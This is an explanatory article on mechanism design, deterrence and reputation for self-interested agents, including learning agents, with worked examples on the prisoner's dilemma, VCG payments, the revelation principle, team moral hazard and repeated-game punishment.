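# Mechanism design, reputation and sanctions for self-interested learning agents

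## Self-interested agents and three ways to change their incentives

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and game theory that starts from a desired outcome, such as honest bids, fair shares of a common cost or kept promises, and looks for rules under which people who care only about their own payoffs will bring it about. Most game theory instead takes the rules as given and predicts what self-interested participants will do under them. The economist Leonid Hurwicz founded the field in 1960, and in 1972 he made incentives central to it by asking when participants would have reason to tell the truth. He shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson for work on mechanism design.

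Formal rules, reputation and sanctions can each make bad conduct unprofitable. A trader who cheats may find that nobody will deal with him next year, and neighbours can punish an offender without asking any authority. Reputation and sanctions thus change incentives much as a well-chosen payment does. Researchers now apply all three tools to software agents that learn from experience, from simple trial-and-error programs to agents built on language models. These agents do not always behave like the rational participants the theory assumes.

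### The prisoner's dilemma

A game consists of a set of agents, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each agent at every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that sums up everything the agent cares about, including any sympathy or guilt. The running example is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs from *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses them to test language-model agents. Two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The row agent's payoff comes first in each cell.

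| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating costs an agent 1 and hands the other agent 2.

A strategy is an agent's plan for choosing actions. It can be a single action, a set of probabilities over actions or, in a longer game, a rule for what to do after each possible history. A strategy is dominant if it does best whatever the others do. Defection is dominant here, since it earns 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. A Nash equilibrium, a weaker concept, is a combination of strategies, one per agent, from which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) finds equilibria in small games by checking each cell for a profitable switch, and the same check works here. If both agents cooperate, either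 one gains 1 by defecting. If only one cooperates, it gains 1 by switching to defection. If both defect, an agent that switches to cooperation drops from 1 to 0. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both agents would prefer mutual cooperation. A game with this conflict is called a social dilemma.

A promise to cooperate does not help unless something changes the payoffs, because an agent still gains 1 by breaking it.

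### What the designer cannot see

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns agents' reports or actions into outcomes and payments. An auction, for example, turns bids into a winner and a price. Designing a mechanism is hard mainly because the designer usually lacks information. She may face a hidden type, which is something an agent knows about itself and she does not, such as the lowest price a seller would accept. She may also face a hidden action, which she observes only through noisy signals or not at all, such as how carefully a manager runs a project. In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) applies the requirement of incentive compatibility to both problems. A plan is incentive compatible if each agent does best by being honest about its type and obedient in its actions when the others are honest and obedient too.

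His trading example shows how a reasonable plan can fail. A seller values an object at either $0 or $80, and a buyer values it at either $20 or $100. Each value is equally likely, and each trader knows only his or her own. A mediator asks both for their values and, whenever the buyer's is higher, recommends a sale at the midpoint. A seller whose true value is $0 lies because it raises his average profit. If he tells the truth, he sells at $10 to a $20 buyer and at $50 to a $100 buyer, for an average profit of $30. If he claims $80, he sells only to a $100 buyer, but at $90, for an average of $45.

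Myerson repairs the plan by making the lie less attractive. When exactly one trader is eager (a seller at $0 or a buyer at $100), the mediator now leaves that trader a margin of $20 instead of $10, and lets the sale go ahead only five times in six. An eager seller then earns $33.33 on average whether he lies or tells the truth, so he has no reason to lie. However, one time in twelve, two people who could both have gained from a trade don't make one. Myerson shows that no incentive-compatible plan acceptable to both traders can lose fewer trades.

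This plan is incentive compatible only on average over what each trader believes about the other. If the seller overheard the buyer report $100 before making his own report, honesty would earn him $50 and the lie about $67. The stronger standard is incentive compatibility in dominant strategies, under which honesty is best whatever anyone else reports. A fixed take-it-or-leave-it price of $50 meets this standard, since a seller does best to accept exactly when his value is below $50, whoever the buyer is. But no single price works for every pair who could gain from trading, because one such pair needs a price of at most $20 and another needs at least $80. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) explains that constraints that have to hold only in expectation are easier to satisfy, so designers can achieve more with them. But these constraints also depend on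 agents having correct beliefs, which an agent that has just begun to play is unlikely to have.

Two further requirements limit what a designer can do. Individual rationality means each agent does at least as well by taking part as by staying out. A buyer who values the object at $20, for example, will refuse a plan that charges her $25. Budget balance means payments among the agents sum to zero. It holds in the trading example, where the seller receives what the buyer pays, but it generally fails under the truthful payment rules that economists developed from 1961 on.

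### The deterrence condition

For hidden actions, one inequality does most of the work. An agent has no reason to deviate if

gain from deviating ≤ chance of detection × loss that follows.

By the same logic, *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first printed in 1968) treats an offender as someone who weighs the payoff from a crime, minus the expected punishment, against the payoff from the lawful alternative. In the running example, an agent gains 1 by defecting whatever the other agent does, so a fine F imposed with probability p deters defection if pF is at least 1. The fine must therefore be at least 1 if every defection is detected, and at least 10 if only one in ten is.

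Monitoring costs money, while a larger fine costs almost nothing to announce. On this arithmetic, raising the punishment would always seem to increase deterrence, as Stigler (1970) noted in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*. But an agent cannot pay more than it has, so if its assets are worth 2, detection must succeed at least half the time to deter it.

Noisy evidence sets another limit, as an example in Myerson's lecture shows. A project needs capital of 100 and returns 240 if it succeeds. It succeeds half the time under a diligent manager and a quarter of the time under one who abuses the post for a private benefit of 30. The investors see only success or failure. Abuse raises the chance of failure by 25 percentage points, so deterring it requires the manager's payoff to be at least 120 higher after success than after failure, since a quarter of 120 is 30. That difference can come from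 a bonus for success, collateral forfeited on failure, or both. The split doesn't affect the incentive, but it changes how much the investors pay. A manager with no assets needs a bonus of 120, which costs 60 on average, and the project's expected surplus is only 20. Investors lose money unless the manager can put up at least 40 as collateral. They could instead threaten a harsh punishment for failure and pay no bonus, but then nobody would take the job freely, so individual rationality fails.

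When evidence is noisy, "chance of detection" has to mean the *extra* chance of a penalty that comes from deviating. Suppose a monitor in the prisoner's dilemma flags defectors half the time and cooperators a quarter of the time. The fine must then be 4. Two agents who always cooperate will each pay an average of 1 per round in mistaken fines, which leaves them with 1 each, the same as if both had defected with no monitor. If each fine goes to the other agent instead of to an outside authority, the budget balances and the payments cancel out on average, so both agents keep an average of 2.

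The loss in the condition can have three sources. The first is a transfer, a payment to or from an agent that depends on what it reports or does. Tewolde and colleagues study contracts in which the agents agree beforehand on payments between themselves. If each owes the other 1.5 for defecting, a lone defector ends up with 1.5 instead of 3 and a lone cooperator with 1.5 instead of 0. Cooperation becomes dominant, provided someone can observe the actions and enforce the payments.

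Reputation, a record of an agent's past conduct or a belief about it, replaces the payment with the loss of future dealings. Each later round that changes from mutual cooperation to mutual defection lowers the culprit's payoff by 1. An agent that expects to lose three such rounds is deterred by only a one-in-three chance of exposure, and the theory of repeated games can be used to calculate how likely further rounds must be. Reputation doesn't require a court, but other agents must learn what the culprit did and still be able to recognise it later.

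Sanctions are losses that an authority or other agents impose for bad conduct. A fine is both a sanction and a transfer. If peers notice half of all defections and two of them each take 1 from the defector, the expected loss is again 1. But peers usually lose something themselves when they punish, and an agent that won't give up 1 to cooperate may not accept a loss to punish either.

### Agents that learn

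The condition so far assumes an agent that knows the rules and does the multiplication. A learning agent instead adjusts to the payoffs it experiences. It might keep a running average of what each action has earned and shift towards the better one. It need not reason through the rules or even know that other agents exist. In the prisoner's dilemma, such an agent still learns to defect, because defecting earns 1 more on average than cooperating, however often its partner cooperates. If the partner cooperates half the time, for example, defecting averages 2 and cooperating averages 1. Garrido-Merchán notes that naive learners end in mutual defection even in the repeated game, where agents who looked further ahead could sustain cooperation.

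Learners also complicate the case for rare, heavy fines, because the probability and size of a penalty are interchangeable only for an agent that calculates its expected loss. If one in a hundred defections is detected and fined 150, the expected loss per defection is 1.5, and an agent that understands the rule will not defect. A learner has to discover the fine by defecting, and there is about a 60% chance that its first fifty defections go unpunished. A fine of 1.5 on every defection carries the same expected loss, but the learner experiences it the first time it defects.

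More generally, the existence of a good equilibrium does not guarantee that learners will reach it. Agents already at an equilibrium have no reason to leave, but nothing in the definition brings them there from elsewhere. A game can also have both good and bad equilibria. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts can each support full cooperation in equilibrium, given a high enough chance of further rounds where the mechanism relies on them, yet universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four. Learning may also fail to converge at all. Garrido-Merchán sets out a 2003 theorem by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell, which covers a broad class of smooth, memoryless learning rules and shows that none of them converges to equilibrium in every game if each agent's adjustments ignore the others' payoffs. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) contains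 a broader result, that in some games no dynamics of any kind converge to the equilibria. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that its proof needs a game with special numerical coincidences and a demanding definition of convergence. They describe procedures that do converge in games without such coincidences, but show that computing even a single step of them is intractable under standard assumptions of complexity theory. No known rule is both easy to compute and sure to converge in all games. Convergence is easier to guarantee in some classes of game. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) cites a simple rule, due to Young, that reaches an equilibrium in any game where some chain of best replies leads to one from every starting point. A designer who expects agents to learn would do well to aim for a game of that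 sort, since a good equilibrium alone is a weaker assurance.

### Four manipulations

A mechanism that satisfies the deterrence condition in theory can still fail if agents tamper with its inputs. The most important manipulations are misreporting, collusion, false identities, and exploiting a learner's update rule, which is the procedure it uses to turn experience into behaviour.

The eager seller who claimed a value of $80 was misreporting. Agents are also tempted to misreport if fines go to the victim and the victim is the only witness, since each agent then profits by accusing a cooperator. Agents can also collude. A defector who faces a certain fine of 2 can offer the inspector 0.5 to look away and still keep half the gain from defecting. False identities undermine reputation in particular. An agent with a bad record can return under a new name, which wipes out the loss, or pose as several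 satisfied partners and vouch for itself.

An agent can exploit another agent's update rule without a lie, an accomplice or a disguise. Garrido-Merchán gives a game in which a leader always earns 1 more from its first action than from its second, and earns a further 2 whenever a follower picks the follower's second action. The follower earns 1 for matching the leader's choice and 0 otherwise. In equilibrium both play their first action, and the leader earns 2 and the follower 1. If the leader instead commits to playing its first action only 49% of the time, a follower that learns from experience shifts to its second action, which now earns it more on average. The leader's average rises to 3.49 and the follower's falls to 0.51, even though the follower is making the best possible reply to the play it sees.

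## Payments and penalties set by a designer, from 1961

### The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule

In 1961 the economist William Vickrey analysed a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose three bidders value a painting at 10, 7 and 4. None of them can do better than bid what the painting is worth to them, so the first wins and pays 7. That price equals the value the others lose because she takes part, since without her the painting would have gone to the bidder who valued it at 7. Edward Clarke (1971) and Theodore Groves (1973) extended the idea to public projects, and economists now call the general scheme the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the extension came as a surprise because most economists had thought that people would never reveal what a public good was worth to them.

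The designer asks every agent what each possible decision is worth to it, and picks the decision with the highest reported total. She then charges each agent the harm that its presence does to the others. If v_j(x) is agent j's reported value for decision x, and x* is the decision she picks, agent i pays

(highest total of v_j(x) that any decision x gives the others) − (total of v_j(x*) that the others get).

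To see why truth is dominant, subtract this payment from agent i's true value for x*. The agent's payoff is then

(i's true value for x* + the others' reported values for x*) − (the highest total available to the others).

Nothing agent i reports can change the last term, so a lie can help only by changing x*. The designer chooses x* to maximise the sum of all reported values. If agent i is truthful, that sum equals the first bracket, so the designer's choice already maximises agent i's payoff. A lie that changes the decision can only lower the bracket or leave it the same. This holds whether or not the other agents are truthful.

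Suppose three agents value a joint project at +40, +30 and −50. The total is +20, so the project goes ahead.

| Agent | Value of the project | Total value to the other two | Payment | Final payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +40 | −20 | 20 | 20 |
| B | +30 | −10 | 10 | 20 |
| C | −50 | +70 | 0 | −50 |

Without A, the other two would have dropped the project and avoided a net loss of 20, so A pays 20. B pays 10 for the same reason. C pays nothing because the project goes ahead with or without C. An agent whose report changes the decision, as A's and B's do here, is called pivotal. C could stop the project by claiming a loss of more than 70, but it would then owe 70 for the harm to A and B, which is worse than losing 50.

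Now suppose A and B each overstate by 50, claiming 90 and 80. Without A, the reported total is 80 − 50 = 30, and without B it is 90 − 50 = 40, so the project goes ahead in either case. Neither is pivotal any more, so neither pays anything, and their payoffs rise from 20 each to 40 and 30. They don't need a binding agreement, because each one's overstatement removes only the other's payment. Once B claims 80, for example, A pays nothing whether it claims 40 or 90, so A has no reason to go back on the deal.

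The same trick can carry a project that does more harm than good. If C's loss were 100, the project would destroy 30 of value, yet A and B could push it through free of charge by claiming 120 each. In the auction, the bidder with a value of 7 can agree to bid 0, which lowers the price to 4 and leaves the pair 3 to share. (A single agent using two names can play both parts, a problem that belongs with false identities.)

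The VCG rule also leaves the designer with a surplus. In the example, the designer collects 30 when all the agents report honestly. If the designer gave this money to C as compensation, C would gain by exaggerating its loss. If C claimed −69, the project would still go ahead, A would owe 39 and B would owe 29, and C would receive 68 instead of 30. The designer therefore has to keep the surplus from the agents whose reports determine it, but discarding it is wasteful.

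### The revelation principle

The VCG rule asks agents directly for their hidden types. Most real institutions instead use haggling, sealed offers or several rounds of bidding. A designer could hardly compare all such mechanisms, but the revelation principle makes doing so unnecessary. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a mechanism that only asks agents for their types and in which honesty is an equilibrium that produces the same outcomes.

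Myerson's trading example shows how the proof works. A mediator recommends a sale at the midpoint of the two reported values. A seller who values the object at $0 claims $80, and a buyer who expects this can do no better than be honest. The seller therefore always claims $80, every $100 buyer pays $90, and no $20 buyer gets the object. The mediator could produce the same result by announcing that he will treat every seller's claim as $80. A $0 seller then has no reason to lie, because his claim doesn't affect the outcome.

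In general, suppose an agent of type t sends the message m(t) in equilibrium. The new mechanism asks for the agent's type and sends the corresponding message on its behalf. Falsely reporting type s would therefore have the same effect as sending m(s) in the original mechanism. Since the agent could not have gained by sending m(s) instead of m(t), it cannot gain by misreporting its type.

The designer therefore needs to search only among honest mechanisms. Under the midpoint plan, a quarter of all meetings end in failed trades between $0 sellers and $20 buyers, compared with one in twelve under the best honest plan. By the revelation principle, no style of haggling can do better in equilibrium if both traders are free to walk away.

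The principle assumes the designer can commit to the terms she sets. If the mediator could use a seller's admission to rewrite the terms and recommend a price of $1, no seller would admit to $0. Planners who raise a factory's target after every good year have the same problem, known as the ratchet effect, because managers learn to hide what the factory can do. A designer who can't commit may do better with a mechanism that never collects the information.

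It also assumes that the agents find the intended equilibrium. An honest equilibrium exists, but there may be others, such as the joint exaggeration by A and B, even though truth is dominant for each alone. Maskin asked in 1977 when a designer can make *every* equilibrium a good one, for agents who know one another's preferences. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) explains that the designer's goal must be monotonic, which means that if preferences change, an outcome she would have chosen must remain among her choices as long as it doesn't fall relative to any alternative in anyone's ranking. With at least three agents, monotonicity is enough if no single agent can veto an outcome that all the others rank first.

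Novikov adds that the proof requires each agent's message to depend only on its own type. If agents know one another's types and base their messages on them, the designer has to show separately that honesty is an equilibrium.

### Dominant strategies that people miss

An agent with a dominant strategy does not need to predict what others will do, but it must still recognise the strategy. Kagel, Harstad and Levin (1987), in *Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values*, ran both second-price sealed-bid auctions and ascending auctions, in which the price climbs until one bidder is left. In theory the two are nearly the same problem, since a bidder in either should go up to its value and no further. People soon learned to drop out close to their values in the ascending auction, but kept bidding above them in the sealed-bid auction.

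Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, explains the difference. He calls a strategy obviously dominant if, at the moment an agent could first depart from it, the worst result of sticking to it is at least as good as the best result of departing. In the ascending auction, a bidder who values the item at 10 gets 0 if she quits when the price is 6. If she stays and plans to quit at 10, the worst she can get is also 0, so she can see that staying is right without thinking about the other bidders. In the sealed-bid auction, an honest bid of 10 might lose and earn 0, while a bid of 12 might win at a price of 1 and earn 9. To see that 12 is never better, she has to compare the two bids against each possible rival bid.

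Li tested the idea with a procedure in which people take prizes in order of priority. Honesty is the dominant strategy whether they submit ranked lists in advance or choose from the remaining prizes when their turns come. But about 36% of games with lists ended differently from how they would have if everyone had played that strategy, compared with about 7% of games in which people chose in turn.

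Obvious dominance also gives some protection against collusion. If a group of agents agrees to deviate, the first member to do so has a best result from deviating that is no better than its worst result from being honest. That member doesn't gain, so no deal can benefit every member unless they also pay one another. In the joint project, A and B both gained by exaggerating, so no obviously strategy-proof mechanism can reproduce the VCG decisions and payments there. In an auction for one object, the designer can get both efficiency and obvious dominance by letting the price ascend, but for shared projects she often has to choose between them.

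### Three impossibility theorems

Each of these theorems rules out a different combination of properties.

**Gibbard (1973) and Satterthwaite (1975)** studied collective choices without payments, such as elections. Suppose there are at least three possible outcomes, voters may rank them in any order, and each outcome wins for some set of votes. Then, unless one voter is a dictator whose favourite always wins, someone can get a better outcome by lying in some situation, so honesty is not dominant for everyone.

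A designer can make honesty a dominant strategy by limiting the preferences that agents may have. Suppose three people are choosing a room temperature. Their ideals are 16, 19 and 24 degrees, and each is less happy the further the room is from their ideal. If they take the average, the third can pull it up by claiming 30. If they take the middle value, that lie changes nothing, and honesty is dominant. Payments can also make honesty dominant when agents value money in the same way whatever the decision, as the VCG rule assumes. Even then, by a theorem of Roberts that Novikov describes, if agents can have any values over three or more outcomes, the designer can do little more than give some agents' values extra weight or favour some outcomes in advance.

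**Green and Laffont**, in work published in the late 1970s, showed that over a wide enough range of possible values, every rule that always picks the efficient decision and makes truth-telling dominant is a version of the VCG rule, and that no version balances the budget by making payments sum to zero in every case. Suppose two agents each value a project at either +1 or −1. Under any version of the rule, each agent pays an amount that depends only on the other's report, minus the other's benefit from the decision. For payments to sum to zero, the two amounts before subtraction must add up to the project's total benefit, or to zero if it doesn't go ahead. The two cases in which the agents agree contain the same four amounts as the two in which they disagree, so total benefits should be equal across the two pairs. But they come to 2 + 0 when the agents agree and 0 + 0 when they disagree.

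In 1979, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet designed payments that balance the budget by requiring only that honesty be each agent's best choice on average. Their scheme pays each agent the expected benefit of its report to the others. Since this payment doesn't depend on what the others actually report, the designer can charge them for it without affecting their incentives. But some agents would rather not take part in such a scheme. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) showed that when every agent must consent to a public project, the chance of funding it falls towards zero as the group grows. The Academy adds that French villages, unlike English ones, required unanimity to drain marshes or enclose fields, which may help explain why English farming became more productive sooner.

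**Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983)** showed that private information can prevent efficient trade even between two people. They assumed that the buyer's and seller's values for the good are independent and can fall anywhere in two overlapping ranges. Under these assumptions, no mechanism can at once achieve every worthwhile trade, make honesty an equilibrium, leave both traders willing to take part, and do without outside money.

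The VCG rule requires an outside subsidy. The buyer pays the seller's reported value and the seller receives the buyer's. If the buyer values the object at 0.9 and the seller at 0.4, the buyer pays 0.4 and the seller gets 0.9. Each gains 0.5, but the trade creates only 0.5 in total, so someone else has to supply the other 0.5. If both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the subsidy averages one-sixth per meeting. No other rule that achieves every efficient trade can avoid this subsidy. To keep reports honest, any such rule must make a trader's expected profit rise at the same rate as a buyer's value increases or a seller's falls. The designer can only raise or lower the expected profit of all buyers or all sellers by a fixed sum. She cannot lower it, because a buyer who values the object at 0 and a seller who values it at 1 already earn nothing and would leave.

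The loss shrinks as more buyers and sellers join a market, because each trader then has little influence on the price. With public projects, however, larger groups make the problem worse.

### Detection and the size of fines

Agents may also take hidden actions, and the designer's main tools against these are inspection and punishment. Becker looked for the amount of each that would minimize a society's total cost, which he calculated by adding the harm from offences (minus the offenders' gains), the cost of catching offenders and the cost of punishing them. A fine costs society almost nothing, since the money goes to someone else. Prison costs more, because society pays for guards and buildings and the prisoner loses income and freedom.

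If catching offenders were free, the best fine would equal the harm done. It would deter people who stood to gain less than the harm, while others would offend and pay for the damage, so the best number of offences need not be zero. If catching offenders costs money but always succeeds, the fine should also cover that cost.

When detection is also uncertain, the designer can save on inspections by raising the fine. If nothing else mattered and offenders cared only about their average loss, she should make the fine enormous and detection extremely rare. The case for doing so is stronger if offenders dislike risk, because a rare large loss then deters them more than a frequent small one with the same average, and weaker if they like risk. Becker took American crime data from the 1960s as evidence that offenders like risk, because the number of offences responded more to the chance of conviction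 than to the length of the sentence. But the same pattern could arise if people learn about punishment mainly by experiencing it, whatever their attitude to risk.

A fine can't exceed an agent's wealth, so the cheapest policy is to take everything from anyone caught and inspect just often enough to deter violations. Agents with few assets therefore need the most inspection.

Wrongful penalties are another reason to keep fines moderate. Suppose an agent in the prisoner's dilemma gains 1 by defecting, and a monitor wrongly flags 5% of cooperators. If the monitor flags half of all defectors, a fine of 2.22 deters defection, and an honest agent loses an average of 0.11 in mistaken fines. If the designer spends less on monitoring, so that the monitor flags only a tenth of defectors but still 5% of cooperators, the fine must be 20. An honest agent then loses an average of 1, which is everything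 it gains from mutual cooperation. Becker also noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when they think a punishment is too harsh, so a larger fine is less likely to be imposed.

A maximum fine for every offence also leaves offenders no reason to choose a lesser offence. If a thief loses a hand for stealing $5, as Stigler put it, he might as well take $5,000. Suppose an agent can gain 3 from a small offence or 4 from a large one, and the designer catches one offender in five. With a fine of 10 for both, the expected fine is 2, so the agent nets 1 on average from the small offence and 2 from the large one. If the designer lowers the fine for the small offence to 4, it nets 2.2 on average, and the agent chooses it instead. The lighter fine reduces the harm, provided it doesn't tempt too many others into small offences.

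### Pay based on noisy signals

In Myerson's example of the manager, a gap of 120 between the payoffs for success and failure deters abuse, but even a diligent manager ends up on the wrong side of it half the time. If he dislikes risk, investors must pay him extra to accept it. Holmström (1979), in *Moral Hazard and Observability*, worked out how to balance risk against incentives. For each result x, the best wage w(x) satisfies

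1/u′(w(x)) = λ + μ · f_a(x|a)/f(x|a).

Here u′ is what one more unit of pay is worth to the agent, f(x|a) is the probability of result x under effort a, and f_a is the rate at which that probability rises with effort. The constant λ is set so that the agent takes the job, and μ so that it makes the effort. Pay therefore rises with the strength of the evidence that the agent worked hard, so even a very profitable result may earn no bonus if it is just as likely when the agent is idle.

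This affects what a contract should include. Suppose the market collapses half the time, and the project always fails when it does. In a sound market, the project always succeeds under a diligent manager and succeeds half the time under an abusive one, so the overall odds of success are still one half and one quarter. If investors can observe the market, they should penalise only a failure in a sound market. Such a failure happens one time in four under an abusive manager and never under a diligent one. A penalty of 120 therefore still deters abuse, but a diligent manager now bears no risk.

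Holmström's informativeness principle is the general rule that a signal belongs in the contract if it adds information about the agent's action to what the other signals already reveal. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2016) singled out the principle when it awarded Holmström and Oliver Hart that year's economics prize. Many firms ignore this principle. When oil prices rise, almost every oil company makes money, whether or not its chief executive is good, yet VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* notes that bonuses often don't adjust for the performance of the rest of the industry. It cites work by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who attribute this to weak governance at firms with scattered shareholders.

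The principle also explains when to pay agents by comparison with one another. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmström (1982) showed that competition between agents helps only because one agent's result gives information about luck that affected both.

### Teams and the missing outsider

When people work on a joint product, their individual contributions may not be visible. Suppose two people can each make an effort that costs them 30 and adds 40 to the product's value, and everyone sees only the total value. Both should make the effort, since 40 exceeds 30. But if they split the proceeds equally, each gets only 20 of the 40 their own effort adds, which is less than the 30 it costs them, so neither works.

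Unequal shares don't help. If one of the two members shirks, output falls from 80 to 40 and nobody knows who is responsible. To deter both, each member's pay must then fall by at least 30, or 60 in total. But if the team always divides exactly what it produces, total pay falls by only 40.

In this example, an equal split would work if the cost of effort were lower, say 15. Holmström's result is more general because each member can vary its effort by small amounts. At the efficient level, the last bit of effort costs what it produces, so a member who slacks off and reduces output by a small amount ε also saves about ε. Any of the n members could have caused the drop, so to deter this, each member's pay must fall by about ε, for a total of nε. Budget balance allows a total fall of only ε, which is too little in any team of two or more. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives a full proof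 that also covers sharing rules with sudden jumps.

The remedy is to let money go to someone outside the team. In the example, each member could receive 35 if output reaches 80 and nothing otherwise, with the outsider keeping the rest. A member who shirks while the other works saves 30 in effort but loses 35 in pay, so both working is now an equilibrium. The outsider does no work, but is needed to take the money that the members forfeit when output falls short.

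Novikov notes that this remedy leaves a bad equilibrium in which both members shirk, because if one shirks, output cannot reach 80 and the other has no reason to work. The outsider also has a motive for sabotage, receiving 10 when both work and 40 when one shirks. A member who shirks gives up a net gain of only 5, so the outsider could profitably bribe one to do so. If output falls short, the members would rather share the remaining 40 than hand it over, so the threat works only if they cannot renegotiate.

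Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that the outsider's penalty does not generally produce efficient effort when team members dislike risk. But their dislike of risk also makes possible some budget-balanced contracts, in which no money leaves the team. In what he called a "massacre" contract, low output leads to punishment for every member but one, who collects what the others lose. Each member fears this gamble enough to work.

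If the designer can observe individual actions, the problem largely disappears. Novikov describes a scheme he published with Tsvetkov in 2000 that pays each agent its cost plus a small bonus for doing its assigned part, whatever the others do. Doing its part is then each agent's dominant strategy. Goubko later examined the case where agents can form coalitions and pay one another. If each agent's reward takes account of everyone's actions, no coalition gains by departing from the plan, so this kind of scheme can withstand the collusion that defeats the VCG rule. It requires the designer to observe what each agent does and know what it costs the agent.

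### Tasks that nobody measures

Most jobs involve several tasks, and a designer can usually measure only some of them. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that a reward for one task acts as a penalty on the others, because working on them leaves less time to earn the reward.

Suppose an agent is willing to work ten hours a day and doesn't mind how they are divided between two tasks. The designer's benefit is the hours spent on one task multiplied by the hours spent on the other. On a fixed salary, the agent follows the designer's instructions and spends five hours on each, which gives the designer a benefit of 25. If she can measure the first task perfectly and offers a small bonus for each hour spent on it, the agent moves all ten hours there. Her benefit falls to zero despite the perfect measurement, and a larger bonus makes no difference.

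This helps explain why many employees receive a plain salary, even though the 1979 model implies that pay should respond to every informative signal. VoxEU places the 1991 paper among Holmström's attempts to find good reasons for such simple contracts. When part of a job is not measured, weak incentives can be the best ones available. A designer can also give the measurable tasks to one agent and the rest to another, then pay the first a bonus without distracting the second. If one agent has to do both kinds of task, a formula based only on the measured tasks cannot reward work on the unmeasured ones, so the designer has to rely on something outside the contract, such as the agent's interest in being hired again.

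## Reputation in long-run relationships, from the 1980s

An agent that hopes to be hired again may behave well without any contract. In a repeated game, the same agents meet over many rounds and can respond to what happened earlier, so retaliation can replace a designer's payments.

### Retaliation

Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma from the running example, and after each round another follows with probability δ. Each agent cooperates until somebody defects and then defects for ever. If both keep to this rule, each earns 2 per round, for an expected total of 2/(1 − δ). An agent that defects earns 3 at once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if

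2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2.

The deterrence condition gives the same answer. A defector loses 1 in each later round, and the expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), which equals 1 when δ = 1/2. If the payoff from defecting against a cooperator were 4 instead of 3, the agents would have to expect at least two later rounds, so δ would have to be at least 2/3.

The threat is credible in that an agent who expects the other to defect forever can do no better than defect too. But both would gain by forgiving each other and starting again, and if they expect to do that, the threat no longer deters defection. With a shorter punishment, they have less to gain by forgiving. At δ = 0.8, two rounds of mutual defection reduce the culprit's payoff by 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44, which exceeds the 1 it gained, so the agents can return to cooperation afterwards without making defection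 worthwhile.

This depends on the agents not knowing which round is the last. If both know that it is round 1,000, neither can punish what the other does in that round, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 999 can then change what happens next, so they defect in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### The folk theorem

Retaliation can sustain many patterns of behaviour besides cooperation. An agent's minmax payoff is the lowest average payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. In the running example it is 1, since an agent that always defects never gets less. Game theorists had long known that patient agents could sustain any feasible payoffs above this level, and called the result the folk theorem because nobody could say who discovered it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting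 or with Incomplete Information*, proved a version in which agents discount the future and must be willing to carry out every punishment.

That second requirement is hard to meet because in many games the harshest punishment also hurts the agents who impose it. In Fudenberg and Maskin's solution for two agents, both switch to their harshest actions for a fixed number of rounds after any deviation, including a failure to punish. For three or more agents, they add a technical condition under which the group can reward those who punished. The prisoner's dilemma needs neither solution, because defecting is both the harshest action and the most profitable one.

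The theorem is so general that it allows bad equilibria as well as good ones. Suppose the row agent always cooperates, while the column agent defects in two rounds out of every five. The row agent averages 1.2 and the column agent 2.4. If the row agent ever defects, the column agent defects forever and the row agent's average drops to 1. With δ close enough to 1, this lopsided arrangement is an equilibrium, and so is permanent mutual defection. A designer can try to write rules that have only good equilibria, but agents who rely on repetition have to find a good one themselves.

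### Punishment on noisy evidence

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied how a cartel could deter cheating among its members when demand is uncertain. The firms agree to limit output, but each sees the market price and not what the others sell. A low price may mean that a rival has cheated or merely that demand was weak. The firms keep output low while the price stays above a threshold. When it falls below, they compete for several rounds before cooperating again. Nobody cheats in this equilibrium, so weak demand causes every price war, but the firms still have to fight these wars because cheating would otherwise be profitable.

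A simple case shows how much such punishment can cost. A seller earns 1 per round by honesty, 2 by cheating and 0 without trade. Buyers see a public signal of how it behaved, which is bad with probability 0.1 after honesty and 0.6 after cheating. After each bad signal, trade ends for good with probability x. If V is the value to the seller of remaining honest from now on, then

V = 1 + δ(1 − 0.1x)V.

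By cheating once, the seller gains 1 but raises the chance of a bad signal by 0.5, which adds 0.5 · x · δV to its expected loss. Honesty is therefore best if x · δV is at least 2. Since an honest seller also suffers from bad signals, the best x is the smallest one that deters cheating, which makes x · δV exactly 2. Putting this into the first equation gives V = 1 + δV − 0.2, so

V = 0.8/(1 − δ).

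With perfect evidence the value would be 1/(1 − δ), which is 5 at δ = 0.8. The noise reduces it to 4, so x is 2/(0.8 × 4) = 0.625. If δ is below about 0.71, even excluding the seller after every bad signal is not enough to keep the seller honest.

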